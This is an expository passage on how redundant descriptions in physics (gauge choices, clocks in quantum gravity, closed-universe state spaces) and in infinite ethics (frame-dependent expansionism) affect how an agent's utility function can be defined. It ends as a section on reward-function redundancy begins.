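Wallace identifies one main exception, the unitary gauge, which sets the phase θ of a charged matter field ψ to zero at every point. We can do this at each point separately, without solving an equation across space. In this gauge, A is proportional to the local invariant ∇θ − (q/ħ)A, which Wallace used to analyse the Aharonov–Bohm effect. The choice has a physical basis because the matter field supplies the reference direction for phases.

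This gauge fails where ψ is exactly zero throughout a region, and Wallace finds it rather arbitrary where ψ is negligible. It can also discard the overall phase of ψ, which matters in relation to systems outside the model, just as the position of Rovelli's fleet matters once a second fleet arrives. It discards nothing if ψ has a fixed nonzero value at infinity, as it does in the usual account of the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles have mass. But Maas (2019), in *Brout-Englert-Higgs physics*, points out that the average value of the Higgs field depends on the gauge and is always zero in some gauges. An agent should therefore not value that average without specifying the gauge and a reason for choosing it.

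Berghofer and François prefer to construct invariants directly, by a method called dressing. Dressing combines a field with a second quantity, built from the theory's own fields, whose changes under gauge transformations cancel the field's changes. Paul Dirac used this idea in 1955 to combine an electron with the electromagnetic field around it. For two particles on a line, dressing x1 with x2 gives the invariant x1 − x2.

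The gauge x2 = 0 gives the same number, and Wallace and Gomes see no real difference between gauge fixing and dressing. Berghofer and François reply that a dressing field is not a gauge transformation, because the two change differently when we transform the description. In the example, x2 is a particle's position and changes under a shift, whereas the size of a shift is just a number. The distinction does not change any utility's value, but for a designer the dressed formula has the advantage of showing what the agent cares about.

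Singer's theorem also limits dressing. If we could build a continuous dressing from A alone for every connection on the four-dimensional sphere, the dressed potentials would provide exactly one representative of each orbit, which the theorem rules out. Berghofer and François mention a related proposal that quarks never appear alone because no exact dressing of a single quark exists.

A dressing can succeed if the model contains something else to measure against. Suppose we add a marker m, equal to 1 or −1, to the square-root example, and the redundant transformation reverses the signs of z and m together. The product zm is invariant and can lie anywhere on the unit circle, and its imaginary part is an invariant utility with no jump. The new model has two situations for each w, because the sign of z relative to m is now a fact about the world. Similarly, when a theory treats time itself as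 redundant, physicists can use a clock as the reference, and choosing a clock amounts to choosing a gauge.

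## The problem of time and relational observables, 1967 to 2026

In general relativity, the time coordinate is only a label, and changing the label can look like moving the system forward in time. If all the states a system passes through count as one situation, every invariant quantity is constant, and an agent that wants something to change seems to have no invariant utility. Physicists call this the problem of time. They most commonly respond by describing change relative to a physical clock, which gives the agent an invariant utility, but one that depends on the choice of clock.

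### A free particle with an arbitrary time label

Physicists usually give the position q of a free particle as a function of the time t. We can instead give both q and t as functions of a label s, which only orders the moments of the history. Replacing s with 2s, or with any other smoothly increasing function of s, leaves the history unchanged. Physicists call this freedom reparametrization invariance.

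If a prime means a rate of change with respect to s, the Lagrangian for a particle of mass m is

L = ½m q′²/t′.

The momenta are p = mq′/t′ and p_t = −½m(q′/t′)². They satisfy

C = p_t + p²/2m = 0

whatever the velocities are, so C is a constraint in Dirac's sense. The usual formula for the energy, pq′ + p_t t′ − L, gives zero. The Hamiltonian, which generates the motion in s, is therefore just the constraint times an arbitrary multiplier N, and the equations of motion are

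t′ = N and q′ = Np/m,

with both momenta constant.

In the example of two particles on a line, the arbitrary multiplier made both particles drift by the same amount. Here it only sets how fast the history unfolds as s increases. The constraint generates the particle's whole motion, so each gauge orbit is a complete history. For example, if m = 1 and p = 2, the states (t = 3, q = 7) and (t = 4, q = 9) are on the same orbit. The utility U = q is 7 in the first state and 9 in the second, so it is not invariant. The momentum p is invariant, but it stays constant throughout each history.

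### The Wheeler–DeWitt equation

The Hamiltonian of general relativity for a closed universe is also a sum of constraints. In 1967 Bryce DeWitt published the quantum version of the main one, now called the Wheeler–DeWitt equation. *The Problem of Time and Quantum Cosmology* (2011) sets it beside the ordinary Schrödinger equation:

ĤΨ = 0 instead of iħ ∂Ψ/∂t = ĤΨ.

Here Ψ is the wave function of the universe and Ĥ is the Hamiltonian constraint as a quantum operator. The Wheeler–DeWitt equation contains no time variable t, so Ψ does not evolve. *Time in quantum gravity* (2012) explains that the observables do not change either, because an observable has to commute with every constraint, and a quantity that commutes with the Hamiltonian is conserved.

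The free particle causes less trouble. If we replace its momenta by the usual quantum operators, the constraint becomes

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2m) ∂²ψ/∂q²,

which is the ordinary Schrödinger equation. The variable t can act as time because its momentum p_t appears in C only to the first power. The Hamiltonian constraint of general relativity is quadratic in the momenta, so no variable stands out in this way.

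In *Time and Interpretations of Quantum Gravity* (1992), the physicist Karel Kuchař wrote that the quantum state does not seem to depend on time, which makes the theory hard to interpret. He criticised ten major attempts to solve the problem. Chris Isham's lecture notes *Canonical Quantum Gravity and the Problem of Time*, based partly on joint work with Kuchař, sort the attempts by whether they identify time before quantising the theory, afterwards or not at all. *Problem of Time in Quantum Gravity* (2012) lists eight difficulties, including the frozen state, the choice between many possible clocks, and the possibility that no clock works everywhere.

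### Position when the clock reads τ

The free particle has an invariant that describes its motion. For any fixed number τ, let

Q(τ) = q + (p/m)(τ − t).

The Poisson brackets are [q, C] = p/m and [t, C] = 1, so [Q(τ), C] = p/m − p/m = 0, and Q(τ) is invariant. With m = 1 and p = 2, the state (t = 3, q = 7) gives Q(5) = 7 + 2·2 = 11, and the state (t = 4, q = 9) gives Q(5) = 9 + 2·1 = 11. Both results are the particle's position when the clock reads 5, which is a fact about the whole history. Q(6) is 13 in both states. Q(5) and Q(6) are each constant along the orbit, but together they describe a particle that moves 2 units for each unit of clock time.

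In *Partial observables*, Rovelli calls q and t "partial observables" because we can measure each one. A "complete observable" is a quantity that the theory can predict, such as the position q at a given clock reading t. Rovelli compares partial observables to the numbers on the two sides of a card. We cannot predict either number on a card drawn at random, but if a law connects the two, we can predict the number on the back once we have seen the front. In astronomy, a complete observable might be the height of Venus above the horizon when the Sun is 5 degrees above it.

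Dittrich (2004), in *Partial and Complete Observables for Hamiltonian Constrained Systems*, gives a general method for constructing invariant quantities. We choose a quantity f and a clock T, start from any state, follow its orbit until T = τ, and read off f. Starting elsewhere on the orbit changes only how far we follow it, so the result is invariant. It equals the value of f in the gauge T = τ.

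A theory with n independent constraints needs n clocks. General relativity has constraints at every point of space, so it generally needs infinitely many clocks. Dittrich's sequel, *Partial and Complete Observables for Canonical General Relativity*, shows that one constraint is enough for certain choices of f and T. Such constructions are valuable because invariants are scarce in general relativity. Tambornino (2011) points out that even the value of a field at a coordinate point is not invariant unless the field is constant.

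Philosophers disagree about how we observe these relations. According to *How do we Observe Relational Observables?* (2024), John Earman argued that an instrument must respond directly to the coincidence of two values, because neither value is observable alone. Tim Maudlin replied that we can plainly read a clock, read a position and compare them. *Rethinking Symmetry Principles and Partial Observables With Reference Frames* (2024) defends Rovelli's view that we can measure partial observables individually. *What is the connection between quantum relationality and symmetry-based relationality?* (2026) finds the two views compatible, since measuring a partial observable yields a relation between it and the measuring device, as with the gravitational-wave detector. On either view, an agent can get evidence about Q(5).

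### Change, order and duration

These papers do not discuss utilities, but relational observables let an agent value change. If it wants the particle to travel far between clock readings 5 and 10, its utility can be Q(10) − Q(5), which is 10 in the example. An agent can value some kinds of change without a clock, such as a ball rising as high as possible during its flight.

To value order, the agent can reverse the roles of clock and position. The clock reading when the particle passes position x is

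T(x) = t + (m/p)(x − q).

In the example, the particle passes position 0 when the clock reads −0.5 and position 10 when it reads 4.5. Any other clock that always runs forward would put these two events in the same order.

Duration depends more on the clock. Suppose an agent prefers longer lives, and one person lives from t = 0 to t = 3 while another lives from t = 4 to t = 6. The first life is longer on a clock that reads t, at 3 units to 2. The second is longer, at 20 units to 9, on a clock that reads t², which also runs forward over this period.

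In Newtonian physics, a designer has good reason to prefer t to t² as a clock, since free particles would seem to slow down by t². General relativity, however, can leave a choice between equally good clocks. In Rovelli's example, a satellite broadcasts its time to a base on Earth. The satellite's clock and the base's clock are both accurate, but relativistic effects make their readings differ. Each correctly measures time along its own path, and neither is the single correct clock for all events. A designer can still measure a person's life by the clock that person carries, but this choice adds information about what matters.

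A utility that accumulates over time needs a clock too. Suppose q = t from t = 0 to t = 1, and the agent integrates q over the label s. The total is ½ if s = t but ⅔ if s = t². Integrating q over t gives ½ with either label, but then the agent has chosen t as its clock.

In quantum theory, the choice of clock can also affect predictions. *Multiple choices of time in quantum cosmology* (2014) studies models in which the universe contracts and then bounces back. In one example, changing the clock changes the predictions for some quantities by arbitrarily large amounts. The paper concludes that the volume at which the universe bounces must be stated relative to a particular clock. An agent that wanted this volume to be large would therefore have to specify a clock.

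### Clocks that turn back

Dittrich's method gives a single answer if the clock shows each reading only once, or if f is the same every time the reading recurs. Dittrich's first example has the constraint C = q1·p2 − q2·p1, which generates rotations of a plane. If q1 is the clock and r is the distance from the origin, then

q2 = ±√(r² − τ²).

On the circle of radius 5, q2 is both 4 and −4 when the clock reads 3. An agent that wants q2 to be high at that reading therefore has two evaluations of the same situation. The two points are analogous to Gribov copies, because the orbit meets the gauge condition twice.

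When a clock reading has several answers, Rovelli suggests taking the highest. Taking the lowest would also give a single value, but the two rules rank the circles in opposite orders at the reading 3, because the highest answer rises with the radius of the circle and the lowest falls. The utility q2² avoids the problem because it is 16 for both answers.

Taking the highest answer is less useful in Dittrich's second example, where the position of one oscillator is the clock for another. If the ratio of their frequencies is irrational, the path of the two positions eventually passes arbitrarily close to every point of a rectangle. At almost any clock reading, there are then infinitely many answers for the second oscillator's position, spread throughout its range. Their upper limit is the same at every reading, so it contains no information about what happens at a particular time.

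One remedy is to use the clock only while it runs forward. *An algebraic approach to the "frozen formalism" problem of time* (2022) notes that ordinary evolution can generally be recovered only locally for this reason. In both of Dittrich's examples, a formula derived on one stretch of the clock's motion is still invariant along the whole orbit, but this can fail in a chaotic system. Dittrich considers a map that doubles x1 and halves x2 as long as x1 is below ½, so their product stays the same. Starting from (0.1, 0.8), the product is 0.08 for three steps. Because x1 is then 0.8, a different rule applies, and the next state is (0.6, 0.55), whose product is 0.33. An agent could use the formula for a plan that ends within three steps, but not for a longer one.

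### Whether the Hamiltonian constraint is gauge

In general relativity, the momentum constraints move fields around within space, while the Hamiltonian constraint moves from one slice of spacetime to another. The problem of time comes from treating both as gauge. Kuchař (1993), in *Canonical quantum gravity*, argued that only the momentum constraints should count as gauge. We cannot directly observe which slice we are on, but we can tell the data on an earlier slice from the data on a later one, or we would never see anything change. On this view, an observable need not commute with the Hamiltonian constraint. Kuchař called quantities that commute with all the constraints "perennials".

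Rovelli replies that the frozen formalism rules out only change with respect to the coordinate t, which nobody observes, and that physical clocks still change relative to one another. Pons and Salisbury (2005) argue that time is not frozen because symmetry transformations and time evolution are different operations. If we fix the gauge with a condition that depends on time, such as requiring a physical clock to agree with the time label, we get invariants that vary with time.

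Gomes (2026), in *Making Symmetry Explicit*, gives a reason to treat the momentum and Hamiltonian constraints differently without accepting Kuchař's conclusion. The momentum constraints relabel the points of space, and sophistication can treat the results as isomorphic. The effect of the Hamiltonian constraint depends on the geometry itself, so its transformations are not symmetries of a fixed background that all the descriptions share. Sophistication therefore does not work for these transformations when we split spacetime into slices, though it does for descriptions of the whole four-dimensional spacetime, where the redundancy is only a relabelling of points. Gomes still holds that descriptions related by a symmetry represent the same physical possibility.

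The dispute has a limited effect on an agent's choices. The particle model has no momentum constraints, so Kuchař's criterion allows the utility U = q for the state at a single moment. But an agent that compares plans compares whole histories, so it must still specify when it wants q to be high. If it chooses a clock reading, its utility is Q(τ) again. If it cares about every moment, it needs a way to combine the values of q at those moments. Both sides can accept a utility over whole histories that does not depend on the time label.

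### Quantum clocks

Don Page and William Wootters proposed in 1983 that one part of an unchanging quantum universe could serve as a clock for the rest. As a minimal illustration, let the clock have two readings, 0 and 1, and let a spin point up or down. Consider the state

(|0⟩|up⟩ + |1⟩|down⟩)/√2.

Suppose each step of time switches the clock reading and flips the spin. A step exchanges the two terms of the state and leaves the state as a whole unchanged. The spin is certain to be up if the clock reads 0 and down if it reads 1. An agent that wants the spin to be down when the clock reads 1 is therefore sure to be satisfied. If it wants the spin to be down without reference to the clock, the probability that it is satisfied is always ½.

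Philipp Höhn, Alexander Smith and Maximilian Lock, in *Trinity of relational quantum dynamics* (2021), proved that this method is equivalent to using relational observables, provided that the clock does not interact with the rest of the system. They argued that conditioning on a clock reading is the quantum counterpart of describing an invariant quantity in a fixed gauge. They also answered Kuchař's criticisms that the method violates the constraint and gives the wrong probabilities for successive measurements. Finally, they showed that a system with a definite state relative to one clock can be in a superposition of earlier and later states relative to another. An agent's utility "at noon" could then be certain by one clock and uncertain by the other.

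### Closed universes with only one state

Space in a closed universe is finite and has no boundary, like the surface of a sphere, so there is nowhere outside it to put a clock. Recent calculations suggest that the Hilbert space of such a universe, which is its space of quantum states, has only one dimension. The dimension is the largest number of states that a measurement could tell apart with certainty, so a closed universe would have only one possible state.

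Wei's *Observers and Timekeepers* (2025) shows that the single-state problem differs from the problem of time. Both come from the gravitational path integral, which sums over all the spacetimes that fit given boundary conditions. Time freezes because the sum includes every possible metric (the quantity that determines distances and durations). The single state appears because the sum also includes every topology (the way spacetime is connected). A frozen theory can still have many states. The free particle, for example, has a different history for each value of p and Q(0).

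*Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe* (Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao, 2025) reviews three main arguments for the one-dimensional result. One uses the matrix M of overlaps between states and its trace, Tr M, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. For two completely distinct states, M is the identity matrix, so (Tr M)² = 4 and Tr(M²) = 2. For two copies of one state, every entry of M is 1 and both quantities equal 4. In the path integral, (Tr M)ⁿ equals Tr(Mⁿ) for every n and every set of states, so all the states must be the same up to a factor. In a simple two-dimensional model, the overlap between two seemingly distinct states averages zero, but its square averages about 1.

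If this is right, the quotient is useless for representing an agent's values. *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view* (Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues, 2025) notes that every observable on a one-dimensional space is a multiple of the identity. A utility represented by such an observable has the same value whatever happens. Harlow and colleagues conclude that a closed universe can have no external observer. *It from Bit* (2026) similarly takes the result to mean that no "super-observer" could watch closed universes from outside.

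### Putting an observer inside

Harlow and colleagues therefore include an observer in the calculation. They assume that the observer is classical, meaning it has a set of states that remain stable as it interacts with its surroundings. Before carrying out the path integral, they copy the observer's state in this set to a system outside the universe. This gives a state space of about e^S dimensions, where S is the observer's number of degrees of freedom. For an observer with 1,024 distinguishable states, the space would have about 1,024 dimensions. The errors in this description shrink exponentially as S grows, and are of order e^(−10^24) for a human observer.

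Abdalla and colleagues leave the observer inside but restrict the sum over spacetimes. When they compute the overlap between an initial and a final state, they count only spacetimes in which the observer's path connects the two without a break. This removes the spacetimes that made different states overlap, so the state space becomes larger. In a two-dimensional model of gravity, its dimension increases from 1 to d², where d grows exponentially as gravity becomes weaker. They can also label states by the reading of the observer's clock.

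The number of situations that a utility can distinguish depends on the size of the observer under the rule of Harlow and colleagues, but on the universe under the rule of Abdalla and colleagues. Even under the second rule, a small observer can learn only a little about the universe. Under the first, two observers in the same universe might have state spaces of different sizes, and a designer would have to decide whose state space an agent's utility should use.

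### Responses to the observer rules

Physicists have not agreed on a rule. *A no-go theorem for large N closed universes* (2025) says that the proposal by Harlow and colleagues departs significantly from quantum mechanics, and the one by Abdalla and colleagues from the standard rules of the path integral. *Observers seeing gravitational Hilbert spaces* (2025) fits both into a general framework and finds the larger state space unsurprising. In that framework, prescribing an observer's path has much the same effect as giving the universe a boundary, which also allows more than one state. *On observers in holographic maps* (2025) offers a third rule, and *Subregion observer rules from generalized entanglement wedges* (2026) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about observers. *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026) describes the search for such rules as ongoing.

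Other physicists question whether a special rule is needed. *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It* (2025) argues that a large closed universe can have ordinary physics, so observers in small laboratories would experience essentially what we do on Earth. *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026) analyses a model that already contains something that acts as an observer, and finds that the model's state space must have more than one dimension.

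Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, accept that the space of states is one-dimensional, but they make predictions by writing its single state in the larger space of unconstrained descriptions. They use one of the fields as a clock and calculate the relative probabilities of different observations. They argue that these probabilities are stable because observers can access only a small part of the universe. They note that the choice of clock has an ambiguity like Gribov's, which they do not resolve.

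An agent could use these probabilities to calculate expected utility. If an experiment has only two possible outcomes, with weights of 0.03 and 0.01, their probabilities are ¾ and ¼. If their utilities are 0 and 8, the expected utility is 2. A designer who had discarded the redundant descriptions would have only one state left and no outcomes to compare.

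## Adding up value in infinite worlds, 1995 to today

The examples so far of utilities that depend on surplus structure were invented, but ethicists have met the same problem in theories they seriously proposed for comparing infinite worlds. Some of these theories depend on distances in space and time, which depend on what counts as being at rest. Such a theory can imply that setting a planet gently in motion makes the world worse, even if nobody's life changes.

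### Infinite totals

Many moral theories judge an outcome by adding up the value of everything in it. Total utilitarianism, for example, adds up well-being. Wilkinson (2022), in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, points out that the universe is probably infinite according to current physics, and would then contain infinitely many happy and unhappy experiences. The positive values add up to infinity and the negative values to minus infinity, so the total is undefined whatever anyone does, and no outcome has a greater total than another. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, warns that such theories seem to make all our choices ethically indifferent.

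Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe a partial solution shared by almost every theory in the field. We match up the places or people in two outcomes and add up the differences in value. Suppose the first three places have the values 0, 1 and 1 in one outcome and 1, 0 and 0 in the other, and every later place has the value 1 in both. The differences are −1, 1 and 1, followed by zeros, and they add up to 1, so the first outcome is better even though both totals are infinite.

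Adding up the differences in value between two outcomes works only if the order of addition doesn't matter. If infinitely many differences are 1 and infinitely many are −1, adding them alternately keeps the running total at 0 or 1, but adding two gains for every loss makes it grow without limit. Comparing such outcomes therefore requires a reason to prefer one order.

### Expansionism

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997 to take the order from space and time. Their approach, expansionism, adds up the value within a growing distance of a starting point. In Wilkinson's version, world A is better than world B if, for every starting point p, there is a distance r′ such that for all r > r′

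Σ (V_A(x) − V_B(x)) > 0,

where the sum runs over all points x with d(x, p) ≤ r. V_A(x) is the value at x in world A, and d is ordinary distance extended to include time:

d² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² + Δt².

We measure time so that light covers one unit of distance in one unit of time. The worlds are equally good if the sum is zero for every p and all large r.

Vallentyne and Kagan compared a world where happy lives recur forever with one where they occur only once. If space is a line, the recurring world has a happy life at every whole-number position at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the other has one at every whole-number position at time 0 only. Within a distance of 1 from position 0 at time 0, the recurring world has 1 life and the other has 3. Within a distance of 5, the recurring world has 35 and the other has 11, and within a distance of 10, the counts are 148 and 21. The recurring world's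 lead keeps growing with distance, and this is true from any starting point, so expansionism ranks it higher.

### A planet set in motion

Wilkinson's main example is Erid, a planet whose civilisation lasts forever. Its inhabitants are born at regular intervals and all have equally happy lives. A traveller can pass by or stop to visit. A visit would slightly disturb Erid's star and planets, setting the whole system drifting slowly forever. Everyone on Erid would live the same life either way.

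Expansionism implies that it is better for the traveller to pass by. Suppose Erid has one birth per unit of time, counted from the moment of the visit. If the planet stays still, the nth birth is at distance n. If it drifts at speed v, the distance is n√(1 + v²). With v = ¾, this is 1.25n, so a radius of 100 contains 100 births on the stationary planet but only 80 on the drifting one. With a slower drift, the gap takes longer to appear. At v = 0.01, a radius of a million contains 1,000,000 births on the stationary planet and 999,950 on the drifting one. The gap grows without limit, whichever point the radius is measured from.

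An observer moving with the drifting planet gets the opposite ranking, because for that observer the drifting planet is at rest and the other one would be moving, which reverses the counts. Galilean spacetime has no standard of rest, so neither observer is mistaken, and expansionism gives no single answer about Erid. Wilkinson credits Cain's *Infinite Utility* (1995) and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius (2014) with noticing the problem earlier.

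Observers also disagree in special relativity, where each finds the other's clock slow. If Erid moves at four-fifths of the speed of light, births that are 1 unit of time apart for its inhabitants are 5/3 units apart for an observer on a stationary planet. For that observer, a radius of 100 contains 100 births on the stationary planet and 46 on Erid. Erid's inhabitants would count 100 on Erid and 46 on the other planet.

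### Repairs that depend on a frame

One repair, a kind of gauge fixing, has each judge measure distances in their own frame. Every judge then reaches a verdict, but judges at different velocities can rank the same two worlds in opposite orders. An agent could make an outcome better just by speeding up, which Wilkinson considers absurd. If the regions also followed an agent's acceleration, larger regions would no longer contain smaller ones, and some parts of spacetime would never count.

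Another option is to hold that one frame really is at rest. *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this with an example that does not need infinite value. Two people in comas receive brain implants that start working after ten minutes. One implant produces a burst of pleasure every second and the other a burst of discomfort, and together they are neutral. The two people are on spaceships that pass each other so fast that, in each person's frame, the other's clock runs at half speed. In the frame of the person with the pleasant implant, the discomfort starts ten minutes later than the pleasure and comes half as often. If good things are better sooner and bad things better later, the implants together improve the world in that frame but make it worse in the other person's frame.

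The post keeps the preference for sooner benefits and rejects the equality of frames. This amounts to positing one true gauge for ethics, which no experiment could identify. A commenter replied that we cannot learn physics from moral philosophy. Others suggested measuring each experience by proper time, the time that passes on the person's own clock. All observers agree on proper time, so if both implants run for the same amount of it, they cancel in every frame.

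Measuring delay by proper time does not make the preference for sooner benefits consistent. Economists often express this preference by exponential discounting, which reduces a benefit's weight by a fixed proportion for each year of delay. Pivato (2023), in *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, considers an observer who discounts future events by the proper time needed to reach them. Observers at the same point then agree whatever their velocities, but observers at different points can disagree. Even an observer moving at a constant speed can reverse a preference as time passes.

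A more cautious repair is to count one world as better than another only if it is better in every frame. The verdicts are then invariant, but the theory gives none about Erid. *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism*, an extended abstract from 2018, considers treating worlds as equal when their ranking differs between frames, and objects that this makes indifference intransitive. For example, the stationary Erid would be equal to the moving one, and the moving one would be equal to a stationary Erid with one extra happy life, even though the extra life makes the stationary Erid better.

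Arntzenius discussed a proposal by Cian Dorr to replace distances with "double lightcones". A double lightcone has an earlier and a later endpoint, and contains every point that a signal no faster than light could visit on its way from one to the other. All observers agree on the region given the endpoints, but the endpoints also define the velocity of someone who travels steadily between them. If they lie on the stationary planet's path, 300 units before and after the visit, the region contains 300 births on that planet and 100 on one moving at four-fifths of the speed of light. Endpoints on the moving planet's path reverse these counts, so choosing endpoints implicitly chooses a frame.

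### A distance that all observers share

Arntzenius also considered replacing d with the spacetime interval s, where

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt².

In special relativity, all observers agree on s², the squared interval between two events. If a traveller slower than light could get from one event to the other at a constant velocity, |s²| is the square of the trip's proper time. Each planet carries its own clock, so the nth birth is n units of proper time from the visit whether Erid moves or not. If we count from the visit, the two worlds match at every stage.

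Galilean spacetime has no comparable distance. If two events happen at different times, a boost by v = Δx/Δt puts them in the same place, so an invariant distance between them can depend only on Δt. The region within a fixed time of p would extend through all of space and could contain infinitely many lives.

The regions that the interval defines are infinite too, because boosts can be arbitrarily large. A boost moves points within the region |s²| ≤ r but does not change the region as a whole. Applying larger and larger boosts to a small patch can produce infinitely many non-overlapping copies with the same volume, all within the region, so the region's volume is infinite. A disc can be finite because rotations eventually return points to where they started. The 2018 abstract had assumed that the regions were finite.

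Infinite regions can contain infinite value. Wilkinson imagines an agent who can send an endless sequence of valuable events to the right, or a mirror-image sequence to the left. The events lie along paths of light, where the spacetime interval is zero, so even the smallest region around the agent contains all the events in both sequences, and the sum is undefined from the start.

### Starting in the agent's past

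Wilkinson solves this by starting the count from a point in the agent's past. An agent can affect only its future light cone, the events that a signal no faster than light could reach, so the two worlds differ only there. Suppose p is where the agent was one unit of time ago, in the agent's own frame. An event on the path of light leaving the agent as it acts, t units later, has |s²| = (t + 1)² − t² = 2t + 1 from p. The region |s²| ≤ 101 therefore contains only the first 50 units of the path. Wilkinson shows that every region around such a starting point overlaps the agent's future in a finite volume, and assumes that a finite volume can hold only finite value.

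The resulting principle, Relativistic Spatiotemporal Expansionism, uses the sum

Σ (V_A(x) − V_B(x)) over all points x with |s(x, p)²| ≤ r.

World A is better than world B if there is a starting point p from which this sum is finite and positive for all large r, and no starting point from which it is finite and negative for all large r. The worlds are equally good if there is a starting point from which the sum is zero for all large r, and none from which it stays positive or stays negative for all large r. The principle cannot require the sum to be positive from every starting point, because it can be infinite or undefined from some of them, including the agent's own position.

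The new principle can settle some cases in which the ranking depends on the frame. Suppose the moving Erid travels at four-fifths of the speed of light and has two births per unit of its own time, while the stationary one has one. In the stationary planet's frame, the original expansionism counts 100 births on the stationary planet and 93 on the moving one within a radius of 100. In the moving planet's frame, it counts 46 on the stationary planet and 200 on the moving one. When regions are measured by the interval, the moving planet has about twice as many births in every large region, whatever the starting point, so the new principle ranks it higher.

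### Starting points that disagree

Wilkinson concludes that the two original Erid worlds are also equally good under the principle, as are the sequences to the left and right. Both conclusions require that no starting point favour either world, but some starting points do.

Suppose the nth event in each sequence happens n units of time after the agent acts, at a distance of n. Measured from a point 2 units of time before the agent acts and 1 unit of distance to the left, the nth event on the right has |s²| = (n + 2)² − (n + 1)² = 2n + 3, and the nth event on the left has |s²| = (n + 2)² − (n − 1)² = 6n + 3. The region |s²| ≤ 603 contains 300 events on the right and 100 on the left, and the right stays ahead in every larger region. From the mirror-image starting point, the left stays ahead instead, so the principle gives no verdict.

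The same happens with Erid. If we start on the stationary planet, 3 units of time before the visit, the nth birth there has |s²| = (n + 3)², while the nth birth on a planet that moves off at four-fifths of the speed of light has |s²| = (n + 5)² − 16. The moving planet is then at least one birth behind in every large region. If we extend the moving planet's path back and start on it 3 units before the visit, the stationary planet falls behind instead. At lower speeds, the starting points have to be further back.

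Choosing a starting point reintroduces a choice of frame, because a point in the agent's past defines the velocity of someone who travels steadily from there to the agent. The interval is invariant, but a boost that leaves the agent's position fixed moves the starting point. Wilkinson notes that the principle can also be intransitive, and recommends fixing this with a formula from Wilkinson (2021). That formula adds up one world's lead across all regions, so a permanent lead still counts and different starting points still give conflicting rankings.

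### Curved spacetime

In general relativity, matter curves spacetime, and the formula for s² no longer holds over large distances. Wilkinson replaces it with proper times and distances calculated from the curved geometry, and illustrates this with the space around a single massive body. Wilkinson speculates that the method works in almost all realistic spacetimes, including expanding ones, but expects it to fail in some spacetimes where a path into the future can loop back to its own past.

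An agent that moves matter also changes the geometry, so a point in one outcome may have no counterpart, or several, in the other. Wilkinson treats the value of a missing point as zero and adds the values of multiple counterparts.

Pivato objects to a related theory that divides total value by the volume of spacetime. In general relativity, volume depends on the distribution of matter, so moving lifeless matter could change the result even if every life stayed the same. Wilkinson's regions depend on matter in the same way.

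### Averages over people and frames

In the Erid example, one planet's permanent lead is a small number of births out of infinitely many, so an average would ignore it. *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* (Pivato 2023) compares worlds by their average utility per person. It averages over everyone who is within distance r of a chosen centre in at least one frame within distance r of a chosen frame, then lets r grow without limit. If utilities are bounded and the number of people does not grow too fast with r, the share of people affected by changing the centre or frame shrinks to zero, so the limiting average stays the same.

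The two Erid worlds are then equally good because all the lives are equally happy. But neither saving a million lives nor doubling Erid's birth rate would change the average happiness of an infinite population.

Pivato's proof also requires a distance between frames for which going through a third frame is never shorter than going directly. For relativity, Pivato proposes the square root of the kinetic energy that a unit mass at rest in one frame has in the other, but this distance doesn't meet the requirement. With the speed of light equal to 1, a boost by four-fifths of that speed has a length of 0.82. Two such boosts in the same direction total 1.63, but the single boost that combines them has a length of 1.89. Rapidity, a measure of velocity that adds up over successive boosts in one direction, meets the requirement. However, if people are spread evenly through infinite space and time,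 their number would then grow exponentially with r, too fast for the proof.

### Adding up over people instead of places

A theory can avoid frames by adding up differences person by person. Everyone on Erid has the same life in both worlds, so every difference is zero and the worlds are equally good.

But people have no natural order. If a choice makes infinitely many people better off and infinitely many worse off, the sum can again depend on the order in which we add. Wilkinson argues that theories cannot compare any of the outcomes we choose between in practice if they ignore when value occurs.

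Adding up value over people can also conflict with adding it up over times. In Cain's "sphere of suffering", infinitely many immortal people are spread through space, and those inside an expanding sphere suffer while everyone else is happy. At any time, only finitely many people suffer and infinitely many are happy, so the world looks good at every moment. But the sphere eventually reaches each person, who then suffers forever, so each life looks bad overall.

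A further problem arises if a theory treats every relabelling of people as redundant, so that changing who has which life makes no difference. *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements*, another forum post, describes people with utilities …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, who each gain one unit. The new list contains the same numbers as the old one, so the theory cannot count the change as an improvement, although everyone is better off.

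*Infinity in ethics* (Vallentyne 2001) explains that a theory that adds up value cannot both prefer a world that is better at every location and ignore infinite reorderings. *Infinite Utilitarianism* (Lauwers and Vallentyne 2004) defends the preference for a world that is better everywhere, and holds that identities cannot be wholly redundant because they determine who gains.

*Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that a rational agent who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others. It concludes that value, on this approach, must depend on who is judging. Wilkinson rejected the same conclusion in a case where the verdict depended on the judge's velocity.

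## Redundancy in the reward function itself, 1999 to 2026

Utility functions have redundancy of their own, in addition to the redundancy in descriptions of the world that we have mostly discussed so far. For an agent that acts step by step, this redundancy closely resembles the gauge freedom of the vector potential, and machine-learning researchers have dealt with it by a kind of gauge fixing. How much of a reward function is redundant depends on its use and on whether the environment stays the same.

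### Scale and zero point

In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, utilities come from choices between lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a book and a book to nothing, and is indifferent between the book and a 25% chance of the holiday. Then

U(book) = ¼ U(holiday) + ¾ U(nothing).

The agent's choices determine that the book is a quarter of the way from nothing to the holiday, but they do not determine the utilities of the two ends. We can set U(nothing) = 0 and U(holiday) = 1, which gives the book 0.25, or set them to −10 and 30, which gives the book 0. Whether the book has zero utility therefore depends on the scale we choose. The agent makes the same choices with U as with 2U + 5 because both put the book a quarter of the way up.

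*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose one representative from each set of equivalent utility functions. We shift the utilities so that one chosen outcome has utility 0, then rescale them so that their squares add up to 1. With three outcomes, the representatives form a circle, plus a single point for the agent that is indifferent to everything.

### Potential shaping

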